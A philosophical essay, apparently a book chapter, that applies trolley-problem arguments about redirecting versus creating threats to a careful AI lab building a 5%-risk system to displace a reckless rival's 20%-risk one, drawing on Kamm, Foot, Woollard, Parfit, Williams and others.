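One person dies and five live whichever trolley the bystander turns, but Kamm suggests that how the one person comes to die changes how the people involved relate to one another. When the first trolley turns, the one person takes the place of the five, which she calls substitution. When a man falls in front of the first trolley, others use him for their benefit. When the second trolley runs someone over, the bystander treats harm to that person as less important than having a useful tool for saving others. She calls these last two relationships subordination.

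In Voorhoeve's interview *Frances Kamm* (2009), Kamm explained the idea by saying that other people matter in themselves, so their good may compete directly with one person's life, whereas a chain of events that merely leads to their good does not matter in itself. She admitted that, looking back, she wondered what this idea amounted to. She defended constraints more confidently as an expression of everyone's status. If it were permissible to kill one person to prevent five killings, everyone, including the five, would be someone whom others could use in that way.

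Shelly Kagan objected that a rule that makes it harder to justify sacrificing people also limits what others may do to save them, and that being worth saving is a mark of status too. Kamm replied that how much we may do to save a group depends on its size, so it tells us little about the status of each member. Voorhoeve was not fully convinced, because if it takes a certain number of lives to justify sacrificing someone, we do seem to learn something from that number about the value of each life.

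### Norcross's objections

In *Off Her Trolley*, the consequentialist philosopher Norcross (2008) attacked an earlier and longer statement of the principle. He pointed out that on some widely accepted accounts of causation, turning the trolley causes the five to be saved, so there is no special flip side. He also imagined a machine that nobody can stop once it begins transplanting a healthy man's organs into five patients. If the trolley's departure amounts to safety because the track guarantees that it won't come back, then removing the man's organs would seem to amount to curing the patients, because the machine guarantees the transplants. Kamm could answer that a guaranteed result is still a later result. The organs have to go into the patients and start working, whereas nothing more has to happen once the trolley has left.

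Kamm's account of the loop case is harder to defend. She treats being hit from the front and being hit from behind as separate threats, so Norcross asks why being hit at different speeds shouldn't count as separate threats too. Suppose the bystander can save the five by speeding up the trolley so that it hits a very large person crossing the track. By her reasoning, he could say he has freed the five from being hit at the old speed, and the large person's body merely prevents the new threat from undoing this. Most people who believe in constraints would presumably reject that excuse.

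The tractor case also leads to a strange result. Suppose the turned trolley will sever the head of the man on the side track. That can't make it wrong to turn the trolley. Now suppose a tractor also threatens the five, and the severed head will roll downhill and stop it. Since the man's death now helps to save the five, Kamm's principle seems to forbid turning the trolley. Norcross objects that decapitating the man would then be permissible only if it did no good. In her later lectures, Kamm claims only that the loop and tractor cases may differ morally, but this does not remove the difficulty.

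Norcross's example of a missile launch matters more for preemptive building. A missile can divert a meteor that would kill many people, but one of the two scientists in the launch room is dead and the other is unconscious. A general outside can throw in a grenade, which will push the dead scientist's body onto the launch button but kill the unconscious one. Norcross aims the example at people whose only constraint is against using someone as a means, but the grenade kills the unconscious scientist much as Kamm's bomb kills the bystander. Anyone who would let the general throw it has a reason to doubt Kamm's verdict on the bomb, and therefore on the second trolley. Kamm might suspect that the number of lives at stake is swaying them. Norcross stipulates that this number is just below what would override a constraint, but people's intuitions may not reflect that.

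He also doubts that the intuitions are reliable. Borrowing a case from the philosopher Peter Unger, he offered students four ways to respond to a trolley heading for six people:

- do nothing;
- turn it onto three people;
- stop it with a second trolley, killing that trolley's two passengers;
- stop it by steering a large man on motorised roller skates into its path.

Between 75% and 85% said that steering the man was permissible. When other students could only steer him or do nothing, usually 65% to 75% said that steering him was impermissible. Yet everyone agreed that the two extra options made no moral difference. In Voorhoeve's interview, Kamm said that everyone could be wrong about a case, so a poll cannot refute her. But if intuitions shift this easily, her verdict on the second trolley is unreliable evidence.

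Most fundamentally, Norcross thinks we should care about how people fare and not about "the causal mechanics of how they fare". He concedes that he has no conclusive argument for this view. The view would count equally against treating killing as worse than letting die, a distinction he also doubts, so it won't persuade anyone who already accepts a constraint against killing.

Such a person could still prefer a simpler constraint. Muir (2001), in *A Defence of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argues that Kamm's principle gives inconsistent verdicts and that the bystander may not turn the trolley in the loop. She would ask whether the bad effect is a means to the good one. That test alone would not rule out the second trolley, because running someone over doesn't help stop the first. For the careful lab, much therefore depends on whether morality forbids only using people's deaths as a means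 or also forbids killing people with the means one uses.

### The careful lab's system as a mere means

To compare the lab with the trolleys, suppose the outcomes are certain. The rival's system would kill everyone in five cities, and the careful lab's system would displace it but kill everyone in a sixth. The deaths in the sixth city would not help the lab stop the rival, so double effect would not forbid them as intended harm. But double effect would condemn a lab that released a dangerous system to frighten governments into restraining the rival, because that lab would be using its victims. Kamm's principle would condemn that too.

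But her principle also seems to forbid the ordinary plan, in which the lab builds its system, customers and investors choose it, and the rival gives up. The five cities are safe from the rival's system only once that happens. Like the second trolley, the lab's system is a mere means, because it helps to cause their safety, and it directly kills people in the sixth city.

The lab might reply that the world has room for only one leading AI system, so its own system's being in the lead is the same thing as the rival's not being in the lead, which sounds like a flip side. But people are safe from the rival only if its system goes unbuilt or largely unused, and losing the lead doesn't guarantee either. If the lab's lead brings safety at all, it does so by causing the rival to abandon the project or its customers to stay away.

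Kamm would judge harms that result from the rival's absence differently. Suppose the rival shuts down, and a small company it had kept out of the market then releases a product that kills people. The greater good, the world's freedom from the rival's system, has led to a new danger, much as the five's arrival in a safe place brings down the rocks. The principle would permit this if the good were large enough. The lab could not use the same argument to justify deaths that its own system caused.

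The effect of the race, which raises the rival's own risk from 20% to 25%, is harder to classify. The lab's system would cause this extra harm indirectly, by making the rival's system more dangerous, rather like the gas that moves the germs. Kamm's leniency might cover this, although a rival makes decisions and germs don't. If so, the danger from the lab's own system is much more objectionable under her principle than the danger the lab provokes in the rival's, even though each adds five percentage points of risk.

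### From a certain death to a 5% chance

In Kamm's cases the rescuer knows that someone will die, whereas the careful lab's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Kamm states her principle for harms and gives no rule for chances of harm. Suppose the second trolley is certain to save the five and has only a 5% chance of hitting anyone. Many people who would refuse to send it if it were certain to kill someone would presumably send it at those odds.

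That version is much more favourable than the lab's situation, however. It saves five lives for an expected loss of one-twentieth of a life, a ratio of a hundred to one. The rival has only a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, so even a lab that was certain to displace it would remove a 20% chance of catastrophe by imposing a 5% chance of one just as large. That ratio is four to one, slightly worse than the five to one in the original case of the two trolleys. The low probability helps the lab only if what matters is the lab's chance of killing people, not how that chance compares with the danger the lab removes.

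The lab has a better reply, because the same people face both risks. Suppose six workers will draw lots for their places, five on the first trolley's track and one in the path of the second. Before the draw, each has a five-in-six chance of dying if nobody acts, and a one-in-six chance if a bystander will send the second trolley. Philosophers call this judging the plan *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. Each worker has a reason to want the second trolley, so it is hard to see how sending it subordinates any of them to the others. Likewise, if the lab is certain to displace its rival, it cuts everyone's risk from 20% to 5%.

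This seems to be the lab's best answer to Kamm, but it works only if the facts are favourable. If the chance of displacement is only 30%, everyone's risk rises to about 21.6%, and the argument counts against the lab's plan. It also fails for anyone the rival's system would not have endangered. Even when the argument works, it shows only that people have a reason to accept the plan, not that they have accepted it.

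### Starting a flood to stop a fire

Philosophers have debated a similar plan for the climate. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, most likely with sulphate particles in the stratosphere. It might reduce the dangers of climate change overall but disrupt rainfall and hurt people whom climate change would have spared. Its defenders sometimes ask what could be wrong with deliberately changing the climate to reduce risk when humanity is already changing it for the worse.

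Morrow (2014), in *Starting a Flood to Stop a Fire*, answers that moral constraints may forbid an act even if it lowers humanity's risk. As Holstein (2015) describes the argument in *Solar Radiation Management Through an Ethical Lens*, Morrow grants that such an act is permissible if no feasible alternative would lower the risk further and no constraint forbids it, but he disputes the assumption that no constraint applies. In his example, a wildfire threatens the edge of a large city, and the government can stop it by releasing water from a dam, but the flood will destroy a small town. If the government does nothing, it merely allows the fire to burn, whereas releasing the water starts a new sequence of events that harms the town. Morrow concludes that the flood would have to prevent very great damage to be justified.

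Preemptive building has the same structure as sending the second trolley, and in one respect it fits the example better than geoengineering does. Governments helped cause climate change, and Holstein notes that they still sustain it by subsidising fossil fuels, so it is doubtful that they merely allow it. A careful lab that had no part in the rival's project could more plausibly claim that it would only be allowing the harm by staying out. For the same reason, it would have more to justify if it built its own system.

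*Redirecting Threats, the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, and the Special Wrongness* (Smith, 2014), a reply to Morrow, argues that geoengineering redirects a threat. Climate change comes from sunlight whose heat the atmosphere traps, and geoengineering sends some of that sunlight elsewhere, much as a few firebreaks can steer a fire towards a place where it will do less damage. Smith accepts that changes in rainfall may be a separate harm. If turning a trolley threw off splinters that injured someone beside the track, that injury would need a stronger justification than the turn itself. This distinction doesn't help the lab much, because its system leaves the rival's in place and adds a new danger. On Smith's account, a catastrophe caused by the lab's system would be entirely a separate harm, and would need the stronger justification.

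Smith (2016), in *Who May Geoengineer*, later questioned whether redirecting a threat is always easier to justify than creating a new one. Suppose an assassin attacks me at home. If I shoot at him, my bullet might accidentally go through the wall and hit a neighbour, but it seems much worse to change the number on my door so that he attacks the neighbour instead. However, changing the number protects me by giving the assassin another victim, whereas turning a trolley would save the five even if the side track were empty. The example therefore shows only that some redirections use people. Smith thinks geoengineering may resemble changing the door number, because the same cooling that protects some people endangers others. Similarly, the power that lets the lab's system displace the rival's also makes it dangerous. But the danger doesn't help the lab, whose plan would work even better with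 an equally powerful system that was perfectly safe.

Morrow also appeals to double effect. Geoengineers don't intend to harm anyone, but he argues that some side effects are so close to what a person intends that we should count them as intended. In an example he borrows from Foot, explorers are trapped in a flooding cave because a large man is stuck in the exit. If they may not blow him up to clear the exit, they may not blast a new exit right beside him either, since that would also kill him. Geoengineers mean to change the climate, and Morrow thinks the harms of a changed climate are similarly close to their aim. But a catastrophe with a 5% chance is not nearly as close to the lab's aim of displacing a rival as the man's death is to the blast. The argument therefore gives little reason to think that double effect forbids the lab's plan.

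Holstein makes two main objections to the comparison with the flood. The first is that governments have a third option, cutting emissions, which is more like sending a plane to drop water on the fire. The second is that even the less risky of two options may be unacceptable. Pushing someone off a 100-storey building is not permissible just because the alternative was a 200-storey one. The lab faces the same difficulty if it defends its 5% only by pointing to the rival's 20%.

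Her other objection is that the flood certainly destroys the town, whereas geoengineering only might hurt people. *Carbon Emissions, Stratospheric Aerosol Injection, and Unintended Harms* (2017) similarly argues that uncertainty about whether anyone will suffer, and who, lessens the blame for going ahead. But Holstein reports an example by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner that shows why a risk can still matter a great deal. A child is drowning in the middle of a busy lake, and you are in a speedboat you hardly know how to drive. You might reach the child in time, or you might kill other swimmers on the way. Holstein responds that nobody knows the odds with geoengineering, so it is too early to call the risk high. A real AI lab doesn't know its odds either, but not knowing how many people it might harm is hardly a reason for it to go ahead.

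## Whether two AI systems can count as one threat

A lab that builds its own system can compare itself to the bystander at the switch only if its system and the rival's are in some sense the same threat. Thomson admitted that people could invent cases where it is unclear whether a threat is new. To find out whether AI is such a case, we need to know what makes something one threat and not two. Philippa Foot began to address this question in 1984, when she returned to the trolley problem.

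### Starting a fatal sequence and letting one run

In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot kept her distinction between negative and positive duties but found the ordinary words for it unreliable. Someone who arranges a killing hasn't strictly killed anyone, but that makes no moral difference. A doctor who turns off a respirator might count as killing the patient, though this seems no different from letting the patient die. She also didn't think the line between acts and omissions was the right one, since the moral problems would be the same if someone had to switch the respirator on every morning.

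So Foot looked at how the death comes about. We think of a death as the result of a particular sequence of events, which is why a coroner can report what somebody died of. Whoever started that sequence is, in her special sense, the agent of the death, whether or not they wanted anyone to die.

She illustrated this with two rescues in which we are racing in a jeep to save five people from the tide. In the first, we hear of another person in danger elsewhere and leave him to die, because the five would die if we stopped to save him. In the second, a man is trapped on the narrow road ahead. He will be fine if we stop, but we can reach the five only by driving over him. Most people would carry on in the first case and stop in the second. According to Foot, this is because the man on the road has a right that we not interfere with him, whereas the man elsewhere has at most a claim to our help,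 which the needs of the five can override.

The runaway tram looks like a counterexample, because switching the points endangers a man who was safe. Foot replied that it is a special case, in which someone diverts a fatal sequence and does not start a new one. We may divert a flood to where it will drown fewer people, but we may not start a flood to stop a fire, even if the fire would kill more. (Morrow's case of the dam and the wildfire follows this remark closely.)

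She did not explain why diverting should be special. The man on the side track seems to have the same right against interference as the man on the road. Her account therefore has the same gap as Thomson's distributive exemption. But it does provide a test, which is to trace the sequence back from the deaths to where it began. If the careful lab's system causes a catastrophe, the sequence leads back to that lab.

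Foot conceded that we can't always pick out a single sequence. Lawyers tell of a man who sets off into the desert after one enemy has bored a hole in his water barrel and another has filled it with brine. Two AI systems could create a similar difficulty if, say, they fought over the same power grid and the fight cut off a whole country's electricity. But that could happen only if displacement had failed and both systems were running. The lab would then share the blame for a disaster, which wouldn't support its claim to have redirected one.

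### The same harm from a different source

Woollard (2008), in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, defended Foot's approach with several repairs, including one to the idea that a person merely allows harm if the victim was already in danger. The victim must already have been in danger of that particular harm. Woollard takes an example from Shelly Kagan, in which a king stops his queen from choking and at the same moment stabs her in the thigh. She was in danger of something much worse and ends up better off, but he has still stabbed her. So a lab can't defend itself simply by pointing out that the world was already in danger and is now in less.

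Woollard suggests that two harms are the same if they make the same things true of the victim. Being stabbed by one person is the same harm as being stabbed by another, so long as the wounds are alike. This test gives the lab some support, because if either system would kill everyone in the same way, dying because of one would be the same harm as dying because of the other.

The lab's excuse can fail even when the harm is the same, as it did for the SS officer Franz. In Woollard's version, Baxter is about to shoot Victor, but Sassan shoots Victor first, and Victor dies when and how he would have died anyway. Sassan clearly killed him, because Sassan started the sequence that led to his death, while Baxter's was never completed. Two systems can therefore threaten people with the same harm and still be two threats.

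Another repair covers people who join a sequence partway through. A rock is rolling down a tunnel towards a fork, with a man trapped in one branch and nobody in the other. Jones reaches in through a hole and pushes the rock into the man's branch. Jones didn't start the rockslide, and the rock might have crushed the man anyway, but Jones does not merely allow the man's death. To cover this case, Woollard relies on a later footnote in which Foot also counted keeping a sequence going as doing harm. Woollard suggests that when someone either starts or sustains a sequence, their behaviour is part of it, whereas the behaviour of someone who merely allows a harm is not.

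By this standard, the bystander who turns the trolley does harm to the man on the side track, much as Jones does to the man in the tunnel. Redirecting a threat onto people is killing them, and its defenders have to show that the killing is permissible. Even if a lab proved that it had only redirected the rival's threat, it could not say that it had merely let people die.

Removing a barrier to harm is harder to classify. Foot counted it as allowing harm, but someone who pulls away the safety net under a falling acrobat surely does more. Woollard tentatively suggests that removing a barrier counts as doing harm if the barrier is in use and does not depend on the remover's own resources. Her survey of the debate, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, describes two cases by the philosopher Jeff McMahan that fit this suggestion. A firefighter who moves his net away from one falling person to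 catch two others merely allows the first to die, while an enemy who takes the net away kills him. A lab that reassigned its own safety researchers after lending them to a rival would be like the firefighter, whereas a lab that brought about the repeal of a law restraining the rival would be more like the enemy.

### Does it matter whether a threat is new?

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this effort was misplaced. In the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017), he argued that it makes no moral difference whether we impose a new threat on someone or redirect an existing threat from other people to that person.

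This view has intuitive appeal. The man on the side track dies under a trolley because you chose to save five strangers, whether you turn the runaway trolley onto him or run him over with a second one. He might reasonably see no reason to care where the trolley was heading before.

In *Creating and Redirecting Threats* (2021), Victor Mardellat replied that we can learn much from Parfit's arguments, but that they don't show the distinction between redirected and new threats to be irrelevant. Parfit's objections apply to what Mardellat calls the Redirection Principle. Mardellat replaces it with a Causal Sequences Principle, which he says draws the distinction in a way that escapes those objections. He concludes that any moral theory that can soundly justify this principle can solve the trolley problem.

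That condition is demanding, because a principle can withstand every counterexample, and so show where the line runs, without explaining to the man on the side track why the line matters. On Mardellat's conclusion, a moral theory would have to supply that explanation.

If Parfit is right that new and redirected threats are morally alike, and turning the trolley is permissible, then the lab doesn't need to show that its system and the rival's are one threat. It can admit that its system is a new danger and defend it the way the bystander defends turning the trolley. But anyone who accepts Parfit's equivalence and also Thomson's later view that the bystander may not turn the trolley would have to forbid both redirecting the threat and creating a new one.

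Parfit's moral theory might also bring back the distinction in another form. Hooker (2021) explains in *Parfit's Final Arguments in Normative Ethics* that Parfit's third volume develops a version of act consequentialism, which judges each act by its results, but that Parfit then argues that rule consequentialism is more plausible. Rule consequentialism selects the rules that would have the best results if people widely accepted them, taking into account the burden of teaching those rules to imperfect people.

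A rule that lets people create a danger whenever they judge that it will displace a worse one can multiply dangers. If two equally careful labs each believe the other is reckless, both will build under this rule. If each brings a 5% risk of catastrophe and neither displaces the other, the total risk is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, before counting any added risk from the labs hurrying to beat each other. A rule that only lets people divert existing dangers can't have this effect. So a rule consequentialist could have a good reason to treat new threats more strictly, even if a death from a new threat is no worse than a death from a redirected one. This reason depends on developers being poor judges of one another, so it would be weaker if a neutral body could establish who was reckless.

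### One system, or the arrival of advanced AI

Suppose, however, that the distinction between redirecting a threat and creating one does matter. How we judge the lab then depends on how we describe the threat. Imagine that the lab is certain to displace the rival. If the threat is one particular system, the lab removes the rival's threat by creating a new one. If the threat is the arrival of advanced AI, the lab has reduced its risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5%. This is like partly braking a trolley, which is even more innocent than turning it onto someone.

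The two descriptions fit the same facts, so it would be suspicious if the lab could justify itself by choosing whichever one favored it. Sassan could likewise say that the threat to Victor was "being shot today" and that he only changed who fired. In Thomson's hospital case, the staff who pump up the ceiling and release lethal fumes could say that the threat was "patients dying in this building" and that they moved it from five patients to one. If descriptions this broad are acceptable, almost anything counts as redirecting a threat, and the distinction between redirecting and creating one rules out almost nothing. Someone who accepts that result agrees with Parfit and has no need to claim that the lab redirects a threat.

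A defender of the broad description therefore needs a reason that doesn't also excuse Sassan. One possible reason is that the two systems have a common source. Kamm mentions a flood heading for a large city, which someone might divert towards a country town. The flood remains one threat because the water that reaches the town is the water that would have reached the city. Similarly, the lab may hire away the rival's researchers, buy chips the rival needed and win its customers, which would make the two projects less separate than two unrelated trolleys. But researchers and chips don't endanger anyone until somebody uses them to build a dangerous system, and the lab does that. Someone who drained a reservoir that was about to flood a city, then used the water to fill a new one above a town, would likewise be creating a new threat.

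A more popular reason for counting the two systems as one threat is that if one company doesn't build advanced AI then another will, so perhaps the threat doesn't belong to any particular company. But according to Woollard's survey, the answer depends on whether the harmful sequence is suitably independent of the agent's behaviour, and nobody has fully explained what this independence is. The arrival of AI is not very independent of a leading AI lab, because "someone will build it" is a prediction about what developers, including the lab, will choose to do. Unlike a trolley, which doesn't slow down when a bystander leaves the switch alone, the AI race probably slows down when a strong competitor drops out.

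If the arrival of dangerous AI is inevitable, the lab's claim to reduce the danger is also weaker. When another company will always step in, a lab that displaces one reckless rival may only make room for another. The lab then can't count on a high chance of displacement, and in the simplified case, building makes things worse if that chance is below about 37%.

The broad description, which treats AI as one threat, suits some people better than it suits the lab. Suppose two companies have each nearly finished a system, and a government can license only one of them. The government built neither system, and a dangerous one is coming whichever it picks. It can reasonably think of itself as redirecting a single existing danger, and it should choose the safer company. The companies are in a different position because each is building one of the systems.

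### When a rival's project becomes a threat

Even on the narrow description, a lab might redirect the rival's system if that system is already a threat. Whether it is depends on how far along in development a system must be to count as one.

The answer depends on whether the question is about allowing or redirecting. Woollard's survey describes a rescuer who is taking two badly injured men to hospital and passes Charlie, who is trapped in the path of a boulder. The rescuer merely allows Charlie's death, whether the boulder is already rolling or starts to roll several hours later. So a lab that stays out merely allows a catastrophe, even if the rival hasn't started work yet.

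But you can redirect a threat only if it already exists. You can knock a gunman's arm aside while he is aiming. If he has only decided to buy a gun, you can talk him out of it or call the police, but there is no shot to redirect. A rival that has only announced its ambitions is like the man without a gun. Once it has staff, computers and a design, someone could steer the project, and once it has trained a system, someone could change that system.

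A rival can be a threat before it releases its system, just as a gunman taking aim is a threat although he can still lower the gun. A released system that nobody can recall is more like a runaway trolley, though, than a rival that can still stop. The danger is also uncertain, because the rival's system has only a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Woollard considers a rock that has only a 50% chance of killing someone if left alone, and thinks that a person who intervenes so that it does kill the victim has usually done harm, though this depends partly on how uncertain the outcome was. So if the lab's system causes a catastrophe, it is hard to say that the lab redirected a harm that was already on its way.

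A lab that builds preemptively has to start early if it wants its system ready in time to displace the rival's. At that stage, the rival may have little more than a plan. If the lab waits until the rival has a finished system that clearly counts as an existing threat, it has probably waited too long. The lab is therefore nearly always responding to a threat that it predicts.

### Four ways to deal with a rival

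Taking over the rival's project and making it safer would be the act most like turning the trolley. Suppose the lab buys the rival just before release and reduces its system's risk from 20% to 5%. The lab has made an existing threat less deadly without adding a second system. Only the safety work could introduce a new danger, for example if a modification caused a failure that the original system would have avoided.

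But a new owner can usually cancel the release. If the lab releases the system anyway and people die, the lab is part of the sequence that killed them, like Jones with his rock. It can't claim that the system was unstoppable, like a trolley without brakes. The comparison works best for an owner who can change the system but not stop it, perhaps because the sale contract gives other investors the right to release it. Complete control gives the lab the best chance to make the system safer, but it also removes the lab's excuse for releasing it.

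The lab could also join the rival, giving up its own project and sending its staff to help, as OpenAI has pledged to do for a rival in certain circumstances. This creates no second system, and if the staff only make the rival's system safer, they reduce an existing threat. If they also make it more powerful or help finish it sooner, they contribute to the threat. In practice they might well do both, and a reckless rival would have good reason to welcome their help with capability and ignore their help with safety.

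But joining the rival doesn't have to achieve much to be better than building. In the simplified case, a lab with a 50% chance of displacing the rival lowers the total risk from 20% to about 16.9%. If the lab's staff instead joined the rival and reduced its risk to 16%, the world would be slightly safer than if the lab had built, and nobody would have created a new threat.

Outcompeting the rival with a separate system is much less like redirection. It starts a new sequence, as sending a second trolley does, and Foot's remark about floods and fires seems to rule it out. But a variation on Woollard's shooting case gives it some support. Suppose Baxter is about to fire at Victor with a gun that goes off one time in five. Sassan can fire at Victor first with a gun that goes off only one time in twenty, and Baxter will then go home whether or not Sassan's gun goes off. Sassan has no other way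 to stop him.

Victor's chance of being shot falls from 20% to 5%, so if Sassan had time to ask, Victor might well beg him to fire. But if the gun goes off, Sassan has killed Victor with a bullet that would otherwise have stayed in its chamber, and it would be absurd to say that he redirected Baxter's shot. If he was right to fire, it was because firing improved Victor's chances. A lab that builds a separate system is in much the same position. It would do better to drop the claim that it redirects a threat and rely on the *ex ante* argument.

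Building before any rival has begun is the least like redirecting a threat, because there is no threat yet to redirect. It is also the easiest to get wrong, because if no rival ever appears, the lab has raised the risk from zero to 5%. Even if the lab were certain to displace any rival, building would lower the total risk only if the chance of a rival appearing were above 25%. If the lab had a 50% chance of displacing the rival, the chance of one appearing would have to be above about 62%.

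Those figures assume that the lab does nothing to create the rival. But a pioneering lab may show others that the technology is possible, attract investors to the field and train people who later start their own companies. If a reckless rival appears because of the lab's work, the lab can hardly call it a threat that was coming anyway.

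## Shooting one captive when someone else will otherwise shoot twenty

In most trolley cases, a machine endangers five people and the rescuer kills someone who was safe. In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) described a case in which people pose the threat and the person killed was already in danger. Jim, who is on a botanical expedition, walks into the square of a small South American town and finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain explains that they are a random group of inhabitants and that he is killing them to discourage protests. Since Jim is an honoured visitor, the captain offers him the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim has no chance of overpowering the soldiers, and the captives are begging him to accept.

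In Jim's case, the danger comes from another person's decision, and whoever Jim shoots was about to die anyway. His case therefore seems a better model for preemptive building than any trolley bystander's, because the careful lab also responds to someone else's choice and endangers people the rival was already endangering.

Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much happiness they produce, would say it is obvious that Jim should shoot. Williams thought Jim probably should, but he did not find it obvious, and he denied that anyone could establish it by considering only how much happiness each choice would produce.

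### George and the weapons laboratory

Williams discussed Jim alongside George, an unemployed chemist with small children who opposes chemical and biological weapons. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that does research on these weapons. If George turns it down, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research more zealously, which is partly why the older chemist wants George to have it. Utilitarians would tell George to take the job, but Williams thought they were wrong this time.

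The older chemist is making the "better us" argument on a small scale, so anyone who defends a careful lab by comparing it to Jim has to explain why the lab isn't more like George.

Williams began by objecting to the utilitarian view that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. He argued that this view overlooks Pedro's role. Jim's refusal would not make Pedro shoot, and if the captain claimed that Jim had left him no alternative, he would be lying. Similarly, a rival that releases a reckless system can't blame the lab that stayed out. But Williams did not think Jim could call the captives none of his business, and he doubted that a simple distinction between acting and not acting could settle a case this hard.

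Williams put more weight on the difference between one's own projects and other people's. George may have built his life partly around opposing these weapons. Utilitarians expect him to drop that commitment whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the best outcome, and Williams called this an attack on his integrity. The objection is strong for an engineer who thinks nobody should build advanced AI and joins a lab only because of the rival. It is much weaker for founders who always wanted to build AI and only worry about who does it. Williams also noted that the captives have no interest in Jim's integrity. Integrity may explain why a lab isn't obliged to build AI, but it doesn't settle whether the lab is permitted to, which is what the people it endangers need to know.

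Williams left open why Jim's case differs from George's. He wondered how much it matters that the captives are real people standing in front of Jim, rather than hypothetical, future or far away. The victims of an AI catastrophe would be hypothetical and in the future, and most would be far away, so if this matters, the lab's case is closer to George's.

Williams also dismissed the worry that either man would set a bad precedent, because Jim's situation is so unusual and George's so private. But a leading AI lab's situation is neither unusual nor private. He observed that precedents do damage when people copy an act in different circumstances, and a reckless developer can easily describe itself as careful.

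### A lesser evil to prevent someone else's greater one

The philosopher Alan Gewirth went further than Williams in separating what we do from what others do. In his example, terrorists will explode a nuclear bomb over a city unless a lawyer, Abrams, tortures his mother to death. Gewirth held that Abrams must refuse, and that Abrams would not be responsible for the explosion because the terrorists' choice would come between his refusal and the deaths. Gewirth's principle also covers people who cause harm through recklessness, so under it a lab that stayed out would not be responsible for a catastrophe caused by a reckless rival.

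Garcia Gibson (2018) rejects Gewirth's principle in *Two views on political lesser evil*. Suppose Aurora is about to run over Frank on purpose, and Frank can't see or hear her car. If I can easily push him out of the way, I should, even though Aurora would be the one to kill him. That seems right, but pushing Frank to safety harms nobody. The example suggests that the lab has some duty to protect people from the rival, but it doesn't show that the lab may endanger them to do so.

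The American philosopher Thomas Hill takes up that further question in *Moral purity and the lesser evil* (Hill, 2012), an essay first published in 1983. He points out that in a morally perfect world nobody would have to decide whether to do a lesser evil to prevent someone else from doing a greater one. He contrasts "purists", who never do evil whatever it would prevent, with "pragmatists", who always do the lesser evil.

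Garcia Gibson sets out Hill's four reasons for limiting pragmatism. First, people want to treat one another with respect and care. Second, they want their acts to express their values. Third, they need to know their duties in advance, which is impossible if they must always be ready to prevent evil. Fourth, love and friendship would suffer if the most people could promise their friends was not to hurt them unless doing so prevented something worse elsewhere. Hill concluded that we should do a lesser evil only when it prevents a substantially greater one.

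Garcia Gibson answers that letting the greater evil happen also disrespects its victims and betrays one's values. He accepts the other two reasons in private life but not for politicians, who volunteered to be on call, and he concludes that politicians must always do the lesser evil. If that is right, it supports a government's case more than a lab's, because nobody has given a private company the job of choosing between evils on everyone's behalf.

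Both philosophers would do the lesser evil only if it were likely enough to avert a substantially greater one, and Garcia Gibson adds that someone who has no idea of the probabilities should not do it. He also grants that people tend to overestimate what a lesser evil will achieve, especially when they stand to profit from it. That concern applies more to an AI lab, which may earn a fortune by building, than to Jim, who gains nothing by shooting.

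Garcia Gibson also discusses Terrance McConnell, who would forbid a lesser evil that violates someone's rights beyond repair. If a villain will torture A and B unless you torture C, McConnell thinks C would have a much stronger complaint against you if you did it than A and B would if you refused. Garcia Gibson agrees about this case but thinks the verdict would reverse if torturing C spared enough people. Jim's case avoids this problem because the man he shoots is one of the twenty who would otherwise be shot.

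### Whom the lab would kill

Does the lab's case have a C? Suppose the lab is certain to displace its rival, and a catastrophe would kill everyone. If the rival's 20% risk and the lab's 5% risk are independent, there are four possibilities:

| | Rival's system would have been safe | Rival's system would have killed everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab's system is safe** | 76%: everyone lives either way | 19%: the lab saves everyone |
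| **Lab's system kills everyone** | 4%: the lab kills people who would have lived | 1%: everyone dies either way |

The right-hand column matches Jim's situation exactly. He saves nineteen of the twenty captives and kills one who would have died anyway. His case has no equivalent of the 4%. To add one, imagine eighty other villagers watching from the edge of the square, whom the captain doesn't intend to harm. The only weapon Jim can use will free nineteen captives but kill the twentieth and four of the villagers. The captives may beg him to use it, but they can't speak for the four villagers.

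If the lab's system did kill everyone, there is a four in five chance that the rival's system would not have done so, in which case the lab could not say that its victims would have died anyway.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the two systems fail independently. Suppose the lab copies the rival's design and adds precautions, so that its system fails only where the rival's would have failed too. The lab then saves everyone in 15% of cases, and everyone dies either way in 5%. This lab is like Jim, because it never kills people who would otherwise have lived. If instead the two systems never fail in the same circumstances, the lab saves everyone in 20% of cases and kills people who would have lived in 5%. The total risk is 5% in both scenarios, so someone who only adds up risks will see no difference between these labs, but someone who believes in a constraint against killing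 should see a large one.

This lends some support to the idea that similar systems are a single threat. Two systems built with similar methods are still two systems, but the similarity may make it more likely that the lab's victims would have died anyway. But a lab could hardly prove this in advance, because it would need to know how an unreleased system would fail.

### A smaller harm in place of a larger one

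Kamm (2016), in *The Trolley Problem and Aggression*, discusses another way that what would otherwise happen to the victim might matter. In one case, rescuers are about to turn a trolley away from five people and onto one man, which will kill him. They then find they could instead topple the same man into the trolley's path, which would stop it and only paralyse his legs. Toppling him would be wrong if it were the only way to save the five. But Kamm thinks the rescuers may topple him instead of turning the trolley, because they were permitted to turn it even though that would kill him. She calls this the Principle of Secondary Permissibility.

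The principle compares an act with something worse that the rescuers may permissibly do. Pedro may not shoot the captives and the rival may not release a reckless system, so the principle covers neither Jim nor the lab, even though the lab would replace a 20% danger with a 5% one. It might cover a lab that had a permissible but more dangerous option. Suppose a lab could buy the rival's system and reduce its risk to 8%, but could not cancel its release. If buying it were permissible, the lab could perhaps build its own system with a 5% risk instead, even if building it would otherwise be wrong.

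Some philosophers reject the principle even for trolleys. Daniel Schwartz (2016), in *Against substitutive harm*, argues that the people harmed under it are worse off than they would otherwise permissibly have been, and that harming them is morally no different from harming anyone else as a means. The first claim seems plausible, because once the rescuers can save the five by paralysing the man, killing him does needless harm, so they may no longer turn the trolley. His death then seems the wrong thing to compare his paralysis with.

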